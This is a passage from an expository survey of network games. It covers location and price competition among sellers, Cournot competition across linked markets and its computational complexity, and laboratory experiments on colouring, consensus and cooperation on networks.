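If α is above 1, a crowd can be stuck in a very inefficient equilibrium. With two places and α = 9, each person's cost is 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5 when the crowd splits evenly, but would be 1 if everyone gathered in one place. One person is too small to change the cost at either place, but a tenth of the crowd moving together would reduce its own cost to 0.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.2. Auger and colleagues call an equilibrium strong if no sufficiently small group can gain by moving together. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

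Lowering the fee for a place can make everyone worse off. Suppose people choose between two places. The first costs 1 plus a quarter of the share of people at the second. The second costs the share of people there, plus a quarter of the share at the first, plus a fee. With a fee of 0.75, everyone chooses the first place and bears a cost of 1. With a fee of 0.25, everyone chooses the second and bears a cost of 1.25. Nobody gains by moving back, because crowding at the second place raises the cost of the first to 1.25 as well.

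When spillovers are symmetric, the best equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost if all costs are proportional to the numbers present (a price of stability of 1), and at most twice the lowest possible if places also have fixed costs (a price of stability of at most 2). In the proportional case, the total cost is twice the potential, so the same state minimises both.

### Sellers who want the nearest customers

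In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of location, customers go to the nearest seller, and each seller wants as many customers as possible. Prices are fixed, as they are for newspapers, so sellers compete only through location.

Suppose two sellers choose among three spots in a row, with one customer at each. If one seller stands in the middle and the other at an end, the seller at the end wins only one customer. It would get 1.5 by joining the other in the middle, so both end up there. With the beach costs used earlier, the two sellers would stand at opposite ends, where each has a cost of 1, because moving to the middle would raise that to 1.5. A nearby rival is itself the cost in the beach game, whereas in Hotelling's game a rival matters only because of the customers it takes. A seller in Hotelling's game who moves towards a rival wins some of the customers between them.

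Gur, Saban and Stier-Moses (2011), in *The Competitive Facility Location Problem in a Duopoly*, study two sellers on networks where customers live at the nodes and split equally between sellers at the same distance. In any equilibrium each seller gets half the customers, because a seller with less could move to its rival's node and get half.

On a tree, an equilibrium always exists, and in it both sellers choose a centroid. A centroid is a node whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half the customers. If one seller is at a centroid, a rival at any other node can win only customers in its own piece, which is at most half of them. If a seller is not at a centroid, some piece next to it contains more than half the customers, and a rival at the adjacent node in that piece wins all of them. A tree has either one centroid or two adjacent ones, so in equilibrium the sellers are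 at the same node or at neighbouring nodes.

Whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on how customers choose a seller. *Strategic geometry of competing first-passage random walks* (2026) uses random walks instead of distances to determine which seller gets each customer. It finds no pure equilibrium on a six-node tree made of two linked hubs with two leaves each. Both hubs are centroids, and any combination of them is an equilibrium under the nearest-seller rule.

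A cycle may have no equilibrium even when customers choose the nearest seller. In an example from Gur and colleagues, two sellers choose places on a ring of six nodes that alternate between 100 customers and 1 customer. If one seller takes a node with 100 customers, the other can take the opposite node and win 201 of the 303 customers. If one seller takes a node with 1 customer, the other can take an adjacent node and again win 201. Raising one of the 100s to 200 creates an equilibrium with both sellers at that node, because any half of the ring that excludes it has no more than half the customers.

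When an equilibrium exists on a tree, a cycle or a grid, both sellers are at medians, which are the nodes where a single shop would minimise customers' total travel. If both sellers choose the same median, the second shop saves customers no travel.

### How far customers have to travel

In a row of six nodes with one customer each, both sellers may choose the third node, so customers travel a total distance of 9. If the sellers stood at the second and fifth nodes, the total would be 4. Gur and colleagues show that the ratio of these totals, 9/4, is the worst possible on a row with equal numbers of customers at every node.

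The ratio can be much larger if customers live far from the middle. Suppose 100 customers live at each end of a row of 11 nodes and one lives at each node in between. Both sellers stand at the sixth node, and customers travel 1,020 links in total. With a seller at each end, they would travel 25. Adding customers at the ends makes the ratio as large as one likes. For a tree with n nodes and a diameter d of at least 2, Gur and colleagues prove that it is at most

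4δ(n − 1)(d + 1) / [(d − 1)(d + 3)],

where δ is the largest number of customers at a node divided by the smallest. The same bound holds for networks in which no link belongs to more than one cycle, whenever an equilibrium exists. On these networks, adding a link that preserves this property cannot increase travel in the worst equilibrium, as long as an equilibrium still exists.

### More than two sellers

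Sellers all cluster together, as in Hotelling's model, only when there are two of them. *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2026) recounts that, on a continuous line with evenly spread customers, an equilibrium requires the outermost sellers to stand in pairs, since an unpaired one would gain by moving inwards. Four sellers therefore form two pairs, each a quarter of the way from one end. With three sellers there is no pure equilibrium, but there is a mixed one in which each chooses a random point in the middle half of the line.

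When there are many sellers, they tend to locate where the customers are. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) implies that if customers live at finitely many points on a line, with at least a tenth of them at each point, then 20 or more sellers have a pure equilibrium with at least two sellers at every point. Fournier and Scarsini (2016), in *Location Games on Networks*, prove that a pure equilibrium also exists on a network if there are enough sellers. As the number of sellers grows, customers' travel costs approach the lowest possible in the best equilibrium and are at most about twice that in the worst.

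With fewer sellers, the shape of the network matters more. Dürr and Nguyen Kim prove in *Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs* that deciding whether k sellers have a pure equilibrium on a given network is NP-complete, even with one customer at every node. In any equilibrium, no seller has more than twice as many customers as another, because the seller with fewer could move to the other's node and get at least half of its customers. But for a fixed number of sellers on n nodes, customers' total travel distance in the worst equilibrium can be of order √n times that in the best.

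Dürr and Nguyen Kim also describe the equilibria on a ring exactly and show that best responses there can cycle forever. If sellers who share a node earn nothing, however, best responses on a ring always settle, with every seller on a separate node.

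## Prices and quantities when sellers compete only nearby

In Hotelling's location game, prices are fixed and sellers choose where to stand. Many shops, by contrast, cannot easily move but can change their prices every day. Each competes mainly for the customers who live between it and the next shop, so its best price depends on its neighbours' prices.

### Salop's circle

The standard model of this kind is Steven Salop's 1979 model. In it, n sellers stand at equal distances around a circle of length 1, like shops on a road around a lake. Customers are spread evenly along the road, and travel costs them t per unit of distance. Each customer buys one unit from the seller with the lowest total of price and travel cost.

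Suppose seller i charges pᵢ and the seller next door charges pⱼ. A customer at distance x from i is indifferent between them if pᵢ + tx = pⱼ + t(1/n − x), which gives

x = 1/(2n) + (pⱼ − pᵢ)/(2t).

Everyone closer to i than this buys from i. With the customers on its other side added, i loses customers at a rate of 1/t as it raises its price. Its profit is its margin (price minus unit cost cᵢ) times its sales, and this is highest when sales equal the margin divided by t. The best response is therefore

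pᵢ = (cᵢ + t/n)/2 + (the sum of the two neighbours' prices)/4.

Prices are complements because when one neighbour raises its price, a seller raises its own by a quarter as much. If all sellers have the same cost c, they all charge c + t/n in equilibrium. With a cost of 2 and t = 10, the price is 3 with ten sellers and 2.50 with twenty. No seller can profitably take all of a neighbour's customers, because it would have to cut its price by more than t/n, to below cost.

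### How far a cost increase travels

Suppose the sellers stand in a long row, and one seller's unit cost rises by 1. Its price rises by about 0.577, its immediate neighbours' prices by 0.155 each, those of sellers two places away by 0.041 and those of sellers three places away by 0.011.

These numbers follow from the best responses. A seller whose own cost has not changed raises its price by a quarter of the sum of its neighbours' increases. If each step away from the seller with the higher cost multiplies the increase by a constant r, then r = (1 + r²)/4, and the solution below 1 is r = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. The seller with the higher cost raises its price by d. Half a unit of this comes from its own cost, and the rest comes from its two neighbours' increases of rd each. So d = 1/2 + rd/2, and d = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

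When one seller's cost rises by 1, the price increases along the whole row add up to 1. This is because if every seller's cost rose by 1, every price would rise by 1, and by symmetry each seller's increase would be the sum of the same numbers. Sellers therefore pass on a shared cost increase in full, but a seller whose cost rises alone can pass on only 58% of it, and its margin falls by the rest.

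Local competition thus links all prices in the row, but distant ones only very weakly. A seller ten places away raises its price by about a millionth. If prices ten shops apart rise together noticeably, the cause is much more likely to be a common cost or a change in demand than a chain of competitive responses.

The size of the responses does not depend on t or n, but the calculation assumes that the cost increase is small compared with t/n. If the increase is too large, a neighbour may do better by cutting its price sharply and taking all the customers of the seller whose cost has risen.

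### When a third road joins the line

Such price cuts can prevent a pure equilibrium. On a line with linear travel costs, two sellers who are too close together have no pure equilibrium, because a small cut by either wins all the customers behind the other. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and two co-authors showed that two sellers on a line always have a pure equilibrium if travel costs rise with the square of distance. Soetevent (2010) found in *Price Competition on Graphs* that one may not exist when a third road joins the line.

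For example, suppose three roads of length 2 meet at a junction. Two shops with no costs stand on different roads, each at distance 1 from the junction, and the cost of travel is the square of the distance. Everyone on the third road is equally far from both shops, so they all buy from the cheaper one. If the prices are equal and each shop gets half of these customers, either shop can increase its sales from 3 to 4 by cutting its price slightly. If both prices are zero, either shop gains by raising its price and selling only to customers on its own road.

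Unequal prices are not stable either. The shop that serves the third road has more customers who would stay with it after a price increase, so it prefers to charge more than its rival. If it could keep the road at any price, it would charge 13.33 and its rival 10.67, but it keeps the road only while it is the cheaper shop.

If the shops take turns making best responses, each slightly undercuts the other until the price falls to about 1.37. The next shop to move then does better by giving up the third road and charging 4.69 to people on its own road. Its rival raises its price to just below 4.69, and the undercutting starts again. Soetevent found similar cycles on another network. Economists call these Edgeworth cycles and have also found them in petrol prices.

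Soetevent proves that on every network of three roads meeting at a junction, some placement of the two shops leaves no pure equilibrium. In the proof, the shops are equally far from the junction, and the road without a shop is at least as long as each of the others. In the published version of the paper, Heijnen and Soetevent (2018) extend the finding to networks that cannot be reduced to a line or circle.

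An equilibrium in randomised prices always exists with two shops. A simpler market illustrates such pricing. Suppose two sellers without costs share 100 customers, who buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. One seller also has 100 captive customers, who cannot buy elsewhere. This seller can always earn 100 by charging 1, so it never charges less than 0.50, the price at which selling to all 200 customers would earn the same. In equilibrium both sellers randomise between 0.50 and 1, and the seller with captive customers charges exactly 1 with probability one half.

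Moving one shop can restore a pure equilibrium. In another of Soetevent's examples, the third road has length 24. Shop A is 1 from the junction, with 5 of road behind it, and shop B is 2 from the junction, with 6 behind it. In equilibrium A charges 35 and B charges 22. People on the third road within 5 of the junction buy from B because it is cheaper. Those further out buy from A, because travel costs rise with the square of distance, so the extra distance to B costs more on a longer journey. For the same reason, people who live just behind A walk past it to B, while those further behind A buy from A. A's customers live in two separate areas with B's customers between them, which cannot happen on a line.

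Whether prices settle can also depend on how sellers adjust them. *Price Competition on Graphs* assumes that sellers play best responses, while *Model of spatial competition on discrete markets* (2022) uses simulations to compare best responses with small price changes. On a line with linear travel costs, two sellers who change their prices one small step at a time settle at Hotelling's equilibrium prices, unless they are close together on the same side of the line. If they jump straight to a best response, their prices can cycle even at locations where small steps would lead them to settle. In simulations on the street networks of real cities, the highest average price rises more slowly with network size than on a square grid, which suggests stronger competition.

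### A shop at every junction

Pinto, Almeida and Parreira (2016), in *Local Market Structure in a Hotelling Town*, study a town with a shop at every junction and dead end. Each road therefore has a shop at both ends, so no two distant shops compete for its customers. Customers are spread evenly along the roads, and travel costs are linear in distance.

If every shop sells to some customers on each of its roads, a shop's best price is half its own cost, plus half of t times the average length of its roads, plus half the average of its neighbours' prices. On a circle with equal roads, this is Salop's rule. Repeatedly substituting this formula for the neighbours' prices gives each price as a weighted sum over routes through the town. Each further step divides a route's weight by twice the number of roads at the shop it leaves, so the total weight of all routes with a given number of steps is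 half that of routes with one step fewer. A shop can therefore approximate its price if it knows the costs and road lengths within a certain number of junctions, and the bound on its error halves each time that number increases by one.

The weaker of two conditions given by Pinto and colleagues is that the largest difference in costs, plus t times the largest difference in road lengths, is less than t times the shortest road. This condition guarantees exactly one set of prices at which every shop sells on all its roads and no shop gains by changing its price slightly. A shop might still gain by cutting its price a lot.

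In one example, a central shop is joined to three others by roads of length 4, 5 and 7. With t = 1 and no production costs, the weaker condition holds, and the candidate prices are 5.33 in the centre and 4.67, 5.17 and 6.17 at the ends. At these prices the shop on the shortest road earns about 10.9, but it could earn about 13.8 by cutting its price to just below 1.33 and taking all the central shop's customers. The weaker condition rules out any other pure equilibrium, so this town has none.

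The stronger condition excludes such cuts. If Δc and Δl are the largest differences in cost and road length, l and L the shortest and longest roads, and k the largest number of roads at any junction, the condition is

Δc + tΔl ≤ (2tl − Δc)² / (8tkL).

When all roads have the same length, it is enough that Δc is at most tl/(2k + 1). In the long row of sellers, k is 2 and l is 1/n, so the calculation of how a cost increase spreads is valid if the increase is at most t/(5n). It may also be valid for larger increases.

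A shop with fewer roads can earn more than one with more roads if its roads are longer, because longer roads make it easier to charge a high price. Pinto and colleagues consider a ring of four shops, with a fifth at the end of a side road. One shop on the ring has three roads of length 5, including the side road, and the shop opposite has two roads of length 8. With t = 1 and no costs, the shop with three roads earns 45.7 and the shop with two earns 52.1.

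### Similar products instead of nearby shops

The same approach can describe products that differ in taste or design. In Ushchev and Zenou (2018), *Price Competition in Product Variety Networks*, each firm sells one variety, and a link joins two varieties that are direct substitutes. Each customer has a favourite variety, and their willingness to pay for another falls by a factor φ for every link between it and the favourite. Unlike Salop's customers, they can buy several varieties in any amount.

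Suppose varieties A, B and C are linked in a line. If A's price rises, customers buy less A and more B. Since B is also a substitute for C, they then buy less C. Let δ measure how substitutable linked varieties are. With δ = 0.3, an increase of 1 in A's price raises B's best price by 0.15 but lowers C's by about 0.05. Ushchev and Zenou sum this up as "my enemy's enemy is my friend": prices are complements for direct rivals but can be substitutes for firms two links apart.

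Customers can adjust all their purchases, so a firm's best price depends directly on the prices of firms it has no link to. The model is therefore not a graphical game on the product network, even though only linked varieties are direct substitutes.

Ushchev and Zenou prove that the equilibrium is unique if δ is small enough. Prices then follow a version of Bonacich centrality in which even-length walks count positively and odd-length walks count negatively. Each link also has a weight that depends on the positions of the two firms it connects.

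A firm in the centre of the network is close to more customers' favourites but also has more direct rivals. In one of their examples, a central firm is linked to five others and φ is 0.6. If the highest willingness to pay is 1 and production is free, the equilibrium prices are:

| δ | Central firm's price | Other firms' price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

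When δ is 0.20, each outer firm also earns about 14% more than the central one. The central firm therefore has the most market power only if the products are fairly poor substitutes.

New links add rivals, but they can also raise prices by bringing each product closer to customers' favourites. Suppose four varieties form a ring and δ is 0.05. Linking every pair raises the price from 0.267 to 0.290 if φ is 0.5, but lowers it from 0.475 to 0.463 if φ is 1, when all varieties are already equally attractive to every customer. Ushchev and Zenou state in a proposition that prices fall for intermediate values of φ and rise otherwise. Their price formula implies the reverse, because the benefit of being closer to customers disappears as φ approaches either 0 or 1.

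### Quantities in linked markets

In other industries, firms decide how much to deliver to each market, and the price adjusts until everything is sold. Economists call this Cournot competition. In the network version, each firm can reach only some markets, so two firms may be rivals in one region and face different competitors elsewhere.

If production costs are proportional to output and capacity is unlimited, each market can be solved separately. The markets become linked when the cost of another unit depends on how much the firm already produces. If that cost rises with output, a firm that sells more in one market has a higher cost of supplying the others.

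Suppose firm 1 supplies markets A and B, and firm 2 supplies B and C. The price in each market is 11 minus the total quantity sold there, and a firm's marginal cost equals its total output. In equilibrium firm 1 sells 3 units in A and 2 in B, and firm 2 sells 2 in B and 3 in C. If demand in A grows so that the price there becomes 12 minus the quantity, the effects spread as follows:

| Market | Change in firm 1's sales | Change in firm 2's sales | Change in price |
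|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.38 | | +0.62 |
| B | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| C | | −0.02 | +0.02 |

Firm 1 sells more in A, which raises its marginal cost, so it sells less in B. Firm 2 replaces part of the lost supply in B and sells less in C. Customers in C then pay slightly more because of a change in a market their supplier does not serve.

*Cournot Competition on a Network of Markets and Firms* (Ilkilic, 2009) proves that every network has a unique equilibrium when demand is linear and costs are quadratic, and expresses the equilibrium quantities using a centrality measure. *Cournot Competition in Networked Markets* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and İlkılıç, 2019) relates the equilibrium to the supply paths between firms and markets, and studies what happens when firms merge or enter new markets.

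Access to a new market can make a firm worse off. Suppose two firms with the same costs as before share a single market, where the price is 11 minus the quantity. Each sells 2.75 and earns about 11.34. Now let one of them also sell in a small market where the price is 3 minus the quantity. It sells about 0.10 there, which raises its marginal cost, so it sells less in the shared market and its rival sells more. Its total profit falls to about 11.32. The firm would earn more if it could commit to staying out of the small market, but it gains by selling there for any given output of its rival.

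In an earlier version of their paper, Bimpikis and colleagues also consider a cartel of all the firms. The cartel maximises profit by allocating the markets among its members, so that each firm supplies only the markets allocated to it.

### Why linear demand is easy

With linear demand, the game has a potential function. If the price in each market is a − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold there, the potential is

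the sum over markets of (aQ − Q²/2), minus all firms' costs, minus half the sum of the squares of each firm's sales in each market.

With convex costs, the function is strictly concave and has a single peak, so standard optimisation methods can find the equilibrium quickly.

The first two parts of the potential together equal total surplus, the value of the goods to buyers minus the cost of producing them. The firms therefore behave as if they were jointly maximising total surplus with a penalty on large individual sales. If many small firms supply every market, the penalty is small and the equilibrium is close to efficient.

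### How curved demand makes the problem hard

With curved demand, this potential function may not exist. In *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (November 2026), Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi determined exactly how much curvature makes an equilibrium hard to compute. They assume that the price in each market is a polynomial in the total quantity sold there. The price never rises as quantity grows, and it is concave, meaning that it falls more and more steeply. Each firm has a limited capacity and a convex quadratic cost that can depend on how it divides its output between markets. A pure equilibrium always exists in these games, so the only question is how hard it is to find.

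| Degree of the demand polynomial | At most 2 firms per market | At most 3 firms | 4 or more firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| 4 | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| 5 | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| 6 or more | Hard | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means an algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the problem's size and the number of digits of precision. "Hard" means finding one is PPAD-hard at some fixed tolerance. With one firm per market, the problem is easy at every degree because no firm affects another.

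The cutoffs depend on how quickly the demand curve steepens. Let κ be the percentage by which its slope grows when the quantity sold rises by 1%. For example, the demand curve A − Q³ has a slope proportional to Q², so κ is 2. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi prove that κ is at most 2 for demand of degree three, 4 for degree four and 6 for degree five. The bound for degree four holds because the rate at which the slope grows is a quadratic that is never negative, and the value of such a quadratic at the end of an interval starting at zero is at most four times its average over the interval.

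When the curve steepens, a firm's marginal revenue falls in proportion to its own sales. An extra unit sold by a rival therefore lowers a firm's marginal revenue in proportion to 1 + κw, where w is the firm's share of the market. If κ is 6, the extra unit affects a firm with almost the whole market about seven times as strongly as one with a tiny share, so small sellers influence a large seller much more than it influences them.

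If this imbalance is limited, the game is monotone. This means that for any two states, if one multiplies each change in a firm's deliveries by the change in the corresponding marginal profit and adds up the results, the total is never positive. A known algorithm can then find the equilibrium. With h firms in a market, its contribution is monotone for every division of sales as long as κ is at most

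2 + 4/(h − 1).

This limit is 6 for two firms, 4 for three and 10/3 for four, and it always stays above 2. The bounds on κ therefore guarantee monotonicity in every "easy" case in the table.

Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi prove hardness separately, because a problem can lack monotonicity without being hard. They build chains of markets in which each firm along the chain is a small seller in one market and a large seller in another. Influence runs mainly from small sellers to large ones and grows by at least 2% at each of 2,048 steps, while the reverse influence stays small. A chain can therefore represent one player's effect on another in a two-action polymatrix game, where finding an approximate equilibrium is already known to be PPAD-hard. The construction uses the same demand curve in every market, and each firm supplies at most 74 markets.

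The hardness result has little bearing on approximate solutions precise enough for practical use. The tolerance does not shrink as the number of firms grows, but the constants in the proof make it about 2^−197,036 in units of profit. A fast algorithm that brings every firm within a thousandth of its best profit could still exist.

The problem stays easy for demand of any degree if each firm's cost depends only on its total output. The markets then affect one another only through each firm's marginal cost, which is a single number for each firm. This cost condition holds for a factory whose costs are the same wherever its goods go, but it may not hold for a delivery company, because serving one town can change the cost of serving another.

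Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi use this in an algorithm that gives each firm a charge per unit sold. The algorithm calculates how much each firm would sell if it paid the charge, and how much it would produce if it received the charge as its price. In equilibrium the two amounts are equal. The charges start so high that no firm sells anything. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a firm with the largest gap between production and sales and lowers its charge until that gap has roughly halved. Some of its rivals then sell less, so their gaps grow, but by less in total than the chosen firm's gap shrinks. With ten firms and demand of degree four, each step reduces the sum of all the gaps by at least 1/840 of its value, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

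## Experiments with people on networks

The theory so far assumes that players follow some rule, such as best response. Laboratory experiments can show which rule people actually follow. Participants usually see only what their neighbours do. Some experiments also pay them according to their neighbours' choices alone. Others pay them only if the whole network succeeds, so their payoffs depend on more than their neighbours' choices.

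### Differing from one's neighbours

In a graph-colouring problem, everyone in a network must choose a colour that none of their neighbours has, much as nearby wireless networks must choose different channels. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) gave this problem to 55 students over two sessions, with 38 people in the network at a time. Each trial lasted up to five minutes. Participants could change colour whenever they liked, but they had only the fewest colours that could solve the problem. In one session, everyone earned $5 if no two neighbours shared a colour. In the other, each person earned $5 if their colour differed from all their neighbours' at the end, which makes the task a graphical game. The two sessions gave similar results.

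The students solved 31 of the 38 trials, half of those within 44 seconds. The table compares the students with a simple computer program. The program repeatedly picks someone who shares a colour with a neighbour and gives that person a colour no neighbour is using, or a random colour if there is none. Unsolved trials count as 300 seconds.

| Network | Colours | Average distance between people, in links | Trials solved | Average time | Program's colour changes |
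|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 8,265 |
| Ring with two highly connected leaders | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 8,797 |
| Hub network, fewer links | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 1,744 |
| Hub network, more links | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 4,703 |

Adding links to the ring made it easier to colour, although it gave people more neighbours to avoid with the same two colours. On a ring of 38 people, clashes between neighbours come in pairs. When someone who clashes with one neighbour switches colour, the clash just moves to their other side, so it lasts until it meets another clash. Kearns, Suri and Montfort suggest that extra links helped by shortening the distance clashes had to travel. The program did worst on the ring networks that people solved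 fastest, so people were not choosing colours the way it did.

Researchers build hub networks by adding people one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to be linked to people who already have many links. Six of the seven failures were on these networks. The hubs may not be the reason, because these networks also needed more colours. People solved ring networks faster when they could see the whole network, but they failed all four hub-network trials in which they could see it. When they saw only their own neighbourhood, they solved six of the eight hub-network trials.

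On 181 occasions, participants chose a colour that clashed with a neighbour's even though a free colour was available. Many said afterwards that they did this on purpose, to get the network out of a state where it seemed stuck. Models of coordination usually treat such moves as random noise.

### Agreeing with one's neighbours

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, compared colouring with the opposite task, in which everyone must choose the same colour. They began with six groups of six people, with everyone linked to everyone else in their group and single links joining the groups in a chain. They then replaced links with random ones, varying the share replaced from none to nearly all. The same 36 students tried both tasks on 18 such networks. Everyone earned $2 if the whole network succeeded within three minutes.

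The students solved all 18 colouring trials and 17 of the 18 consensus trials. Random links made colouring slower but consensus faster. In the original chain, each group of six can share out the colours with little regard to the other groups. In the consensus task, each group quickly agrees on its own colour and then has little reason to change it, because most members have no neighbours outside the group. Morris showed that cohesive groups like these can stop a convention from spreading.

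The one failure was on an unchanged chain. Shortly before the halfway point, almost everyone had chosen blue except one group, which kept choosing orange. That group eventually switched to blue, but by then orange had begun to spread through the rest of the network, and near the end most people had chosen it.

A simulation in which each player chooses the colour with the fewest clashes reproduced both trends. This rule is close to best response, and it described people better than the earlier program did, perhaps because it doesn't choose at random when every colour clashes. But individuals differed in ways that their position did not explain. In the consensus task, people who often kept a colour that few of their neighbours used had less influence on those neighbours than other players had on theirs.

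### When people prefer different outcomes

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009), 36 students chose between red and blue in each of 81 one-minute trials. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed, but some earned more if they agreed on red and others if they agreed on blue, typically $1.25 for one colour and $0.75 for the other. Each network had about 101 links. The students reached agreement in 55 trials, after 44 seconds on average.

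In 27 trials on hub networks, the researchers gave one preference to the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most neighbours and the opposite preference to everyone else. The students agreed in 24 of these trials, always on the colour the well-connected minority preferred. Most students began with the majority's colour and then changed.

In the other 54 trials, half the students preferred each colour, and they agreed in only 31. They succeeded in 20 of 27 trials on hub networks and 11 of 27 on random ones, although hub networks had seemed hard in the colouring experiment. They also succeeded more often when most links joined people with opposite preferences (14 of 18 trials) than on the other networks (17 of 36). People who could see the disagreement tried the other colour earlier.

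All 81 trials used the same students in a single session, so the results are not independent. The payment rule also limits how far the results apply to local games. In the coordination games covered earlier, people need to match only their neighbours, so two conventions can coexist. A single holdout in these trials deprived everyone of payment, which gave people more reason to give in.

### Which equilibrium people choose

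*Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which 580 people each played 40 rounds on networks of 5 or 20 players. Each person's payoff depended only on their own action and those of their neighbours.

One game was a best-shot game, in which actions are substitutes. A person received 100 if they or a neighbour bought a good, and buying it cost 50. When five people, A to E, stand in a line, one equilibrium is for B and D to buy, for a total payoff of 400. Another is for A, C and E to buy, which gives a total of 350 because one more person pays.

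Participants mostly chose the less efficient equilibrium, on the line and on two similar networks. About 88% of choices fitted it. The share of groups in which all five people followed it rose from 37% in the first 20 rounds to 68% in the last 20. Charness and colleagues explain this by the harm that mistakes do. If A, C and E are the buyers and one of them stops, only that person goes without the good. If B and D are the buyers and B stops, A goes without it too.

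The other game had complements. An inactive person received 50, and an active one received 33.33 for each active neighbour, so being active earned more only with at least two active neighbours. On the line, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be inactive. On this network and a similar one, people made the predicted choice 96% of the time. When a further link joined B and D, the three people in the middle formed a triangle and could earn 66.67 each if all three were active. They were active 74% of the time. Three of the four sets of participants coordinated well, while the fourth became less active over time.

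Other participants knew only their own degree and the probability that the network contained the triangle. When the probability was 80%, most people eventually stopped being active. In the last ten rounds, 4% of those with two neighbours and 15% of those with three were active. At 95%, activity was at first about as common as when people knew the network, but then it declined. The risk was small, because a person in the efficient equilibrium would lose out in only about one round in 40. Uncertainty about the network may not fully explain these results, since people who knew the network also knew their exact position in it.

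Uncertainty did less harm when actions were substitutes. People with one neighbour bought the good more than 90% of the time, and those with three bought it at most about 10% of the time, as theory predicts for players who know only how many neighbours they have.

In the game with complements, played on networks of 20 people, the number of links affected which equilibrium people reached. All three networks had one equilibrium in which everyone with at least two neighbours was active and another in which nobody was active. On the sparsest network, activity declined sharply in two of three sessions. On the other two, which each had seven more links, nearly everyone with three or four neighbours stayed active. Equilibrium theory alone does not predict this difference, but more links raise the payoff from coordinating on activity. Only three groups played on each network, so the experiment is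 better evidence that the difference is large than of its exact size.

### Two predictions about cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. Suppose two cooperators get 7 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10, and anyone who meets a defector gets 0. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, defectors earn more than cooperators as long as anyone cooperates.

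In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated the game on a grid, with players who copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. Cooperators survived by forming clusters. If each player has four neighbours and the payoffs are those above, a square of four cooperators surrounded by defectors can grow. Each cooperator earns 14 from its two cooperating neighbours, while each defector beside the square earns 10 from its one cooperating neighbour, so the defectors copy the cooperators.

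Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found a more general condition in 2006, using a different update rule. In their model, a cooperator pays c for each neighbour, who gains b. At each step, a random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a higher chance of copying one that earned more. If the population is large, everyone has k neighbours and earnings have only a slight effect on who copies whom, natural selection favours cooperation when

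b/c > k.

The condition arises because copying makes neighbours alike. When a cooperator and a defector compete to pass on their strategies, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour. This neighbour is worth b, but cooperating costs ck, so the cooperator earns more if b is greater than ck. The condition becomes b/c > k + 2 under a different update rule, in which players also take their own earnings into account and may keep their strategy. In 2017, Benjamin Allen and colleagues extended the original condition to networks of any shape by replacing k with a number calculated from random walks.

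### Testing the predictions

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012) tested these ideas with 1,229 Spanish school pupils aged 17 and 18. They placed 625 on a grid where everyone had 4 neighbours, and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16. The payoffs were 7, 10 and 0, as above. In each round, pupils chose one action towards all their neighbours, then saw what those neighbours did and earned. The pupils played 51 rounds with the same neighbours, then 59 in which the researchers reshuffled the neighbours every round.

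Simulations had predicted high cooperation on both networks, especially the one with unequal numbers of neighbours. Instead, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%, with almost identical curves for the two networks. Since the researchers assigned pupils to the networks at random, this is good evidence that the difference in structure had little effect.

The effect of keeping neighbours fixed rather than reshuffling them is less clear. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) gives average cooperation rates from the same data, which it uses as a benchmark for language models. On the grid, pupils cooperated 36.8% of the time with fixed neighbours and 29.2% with reshuffled ones. On the other network, the rates were 40.5% and 32.2%. Fixed neighbours may have increased cooperation,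 but the reshuffled rounds always came second, when many pupils had already stopped cooperating.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that most earlier experiments had found no gain in cooperation from networks because the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was too low for the number of neighbours. They first placed 109 students on small rings, with two neighbours each and a b/c of 6. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when students kept the same neighbours, but declined when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours.

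They then recruited 1,163 people online and tried all nine combinations of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Each ring had about 24 people. When b/c was greater than the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off after an initial fall. Otherwise it kept falling. It also kept falling when neighbours were reshuffled, even if b/c was high enough. The online games lasted only 15 rounds, so "levelled off" means no clear trend over the last seven. A slow decline like the one among the Spanish pupils would be hard to detect in so short a time. The longer student experiment is stronger evidence of stability, but it covers only one combination.

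The rule does not explain why the two studies differ. Rand and colleagues calculate that the Spanish payoffs were equivalent to a b/c of 5.67, which is greater than the number of neighbours each player had on the grid (four), so the rule predicted that cooperation would succeed there. They point out that the Spanish researchers ran each network only once, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the rule from that experiment.

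### Conditional cooperation instead of imitation

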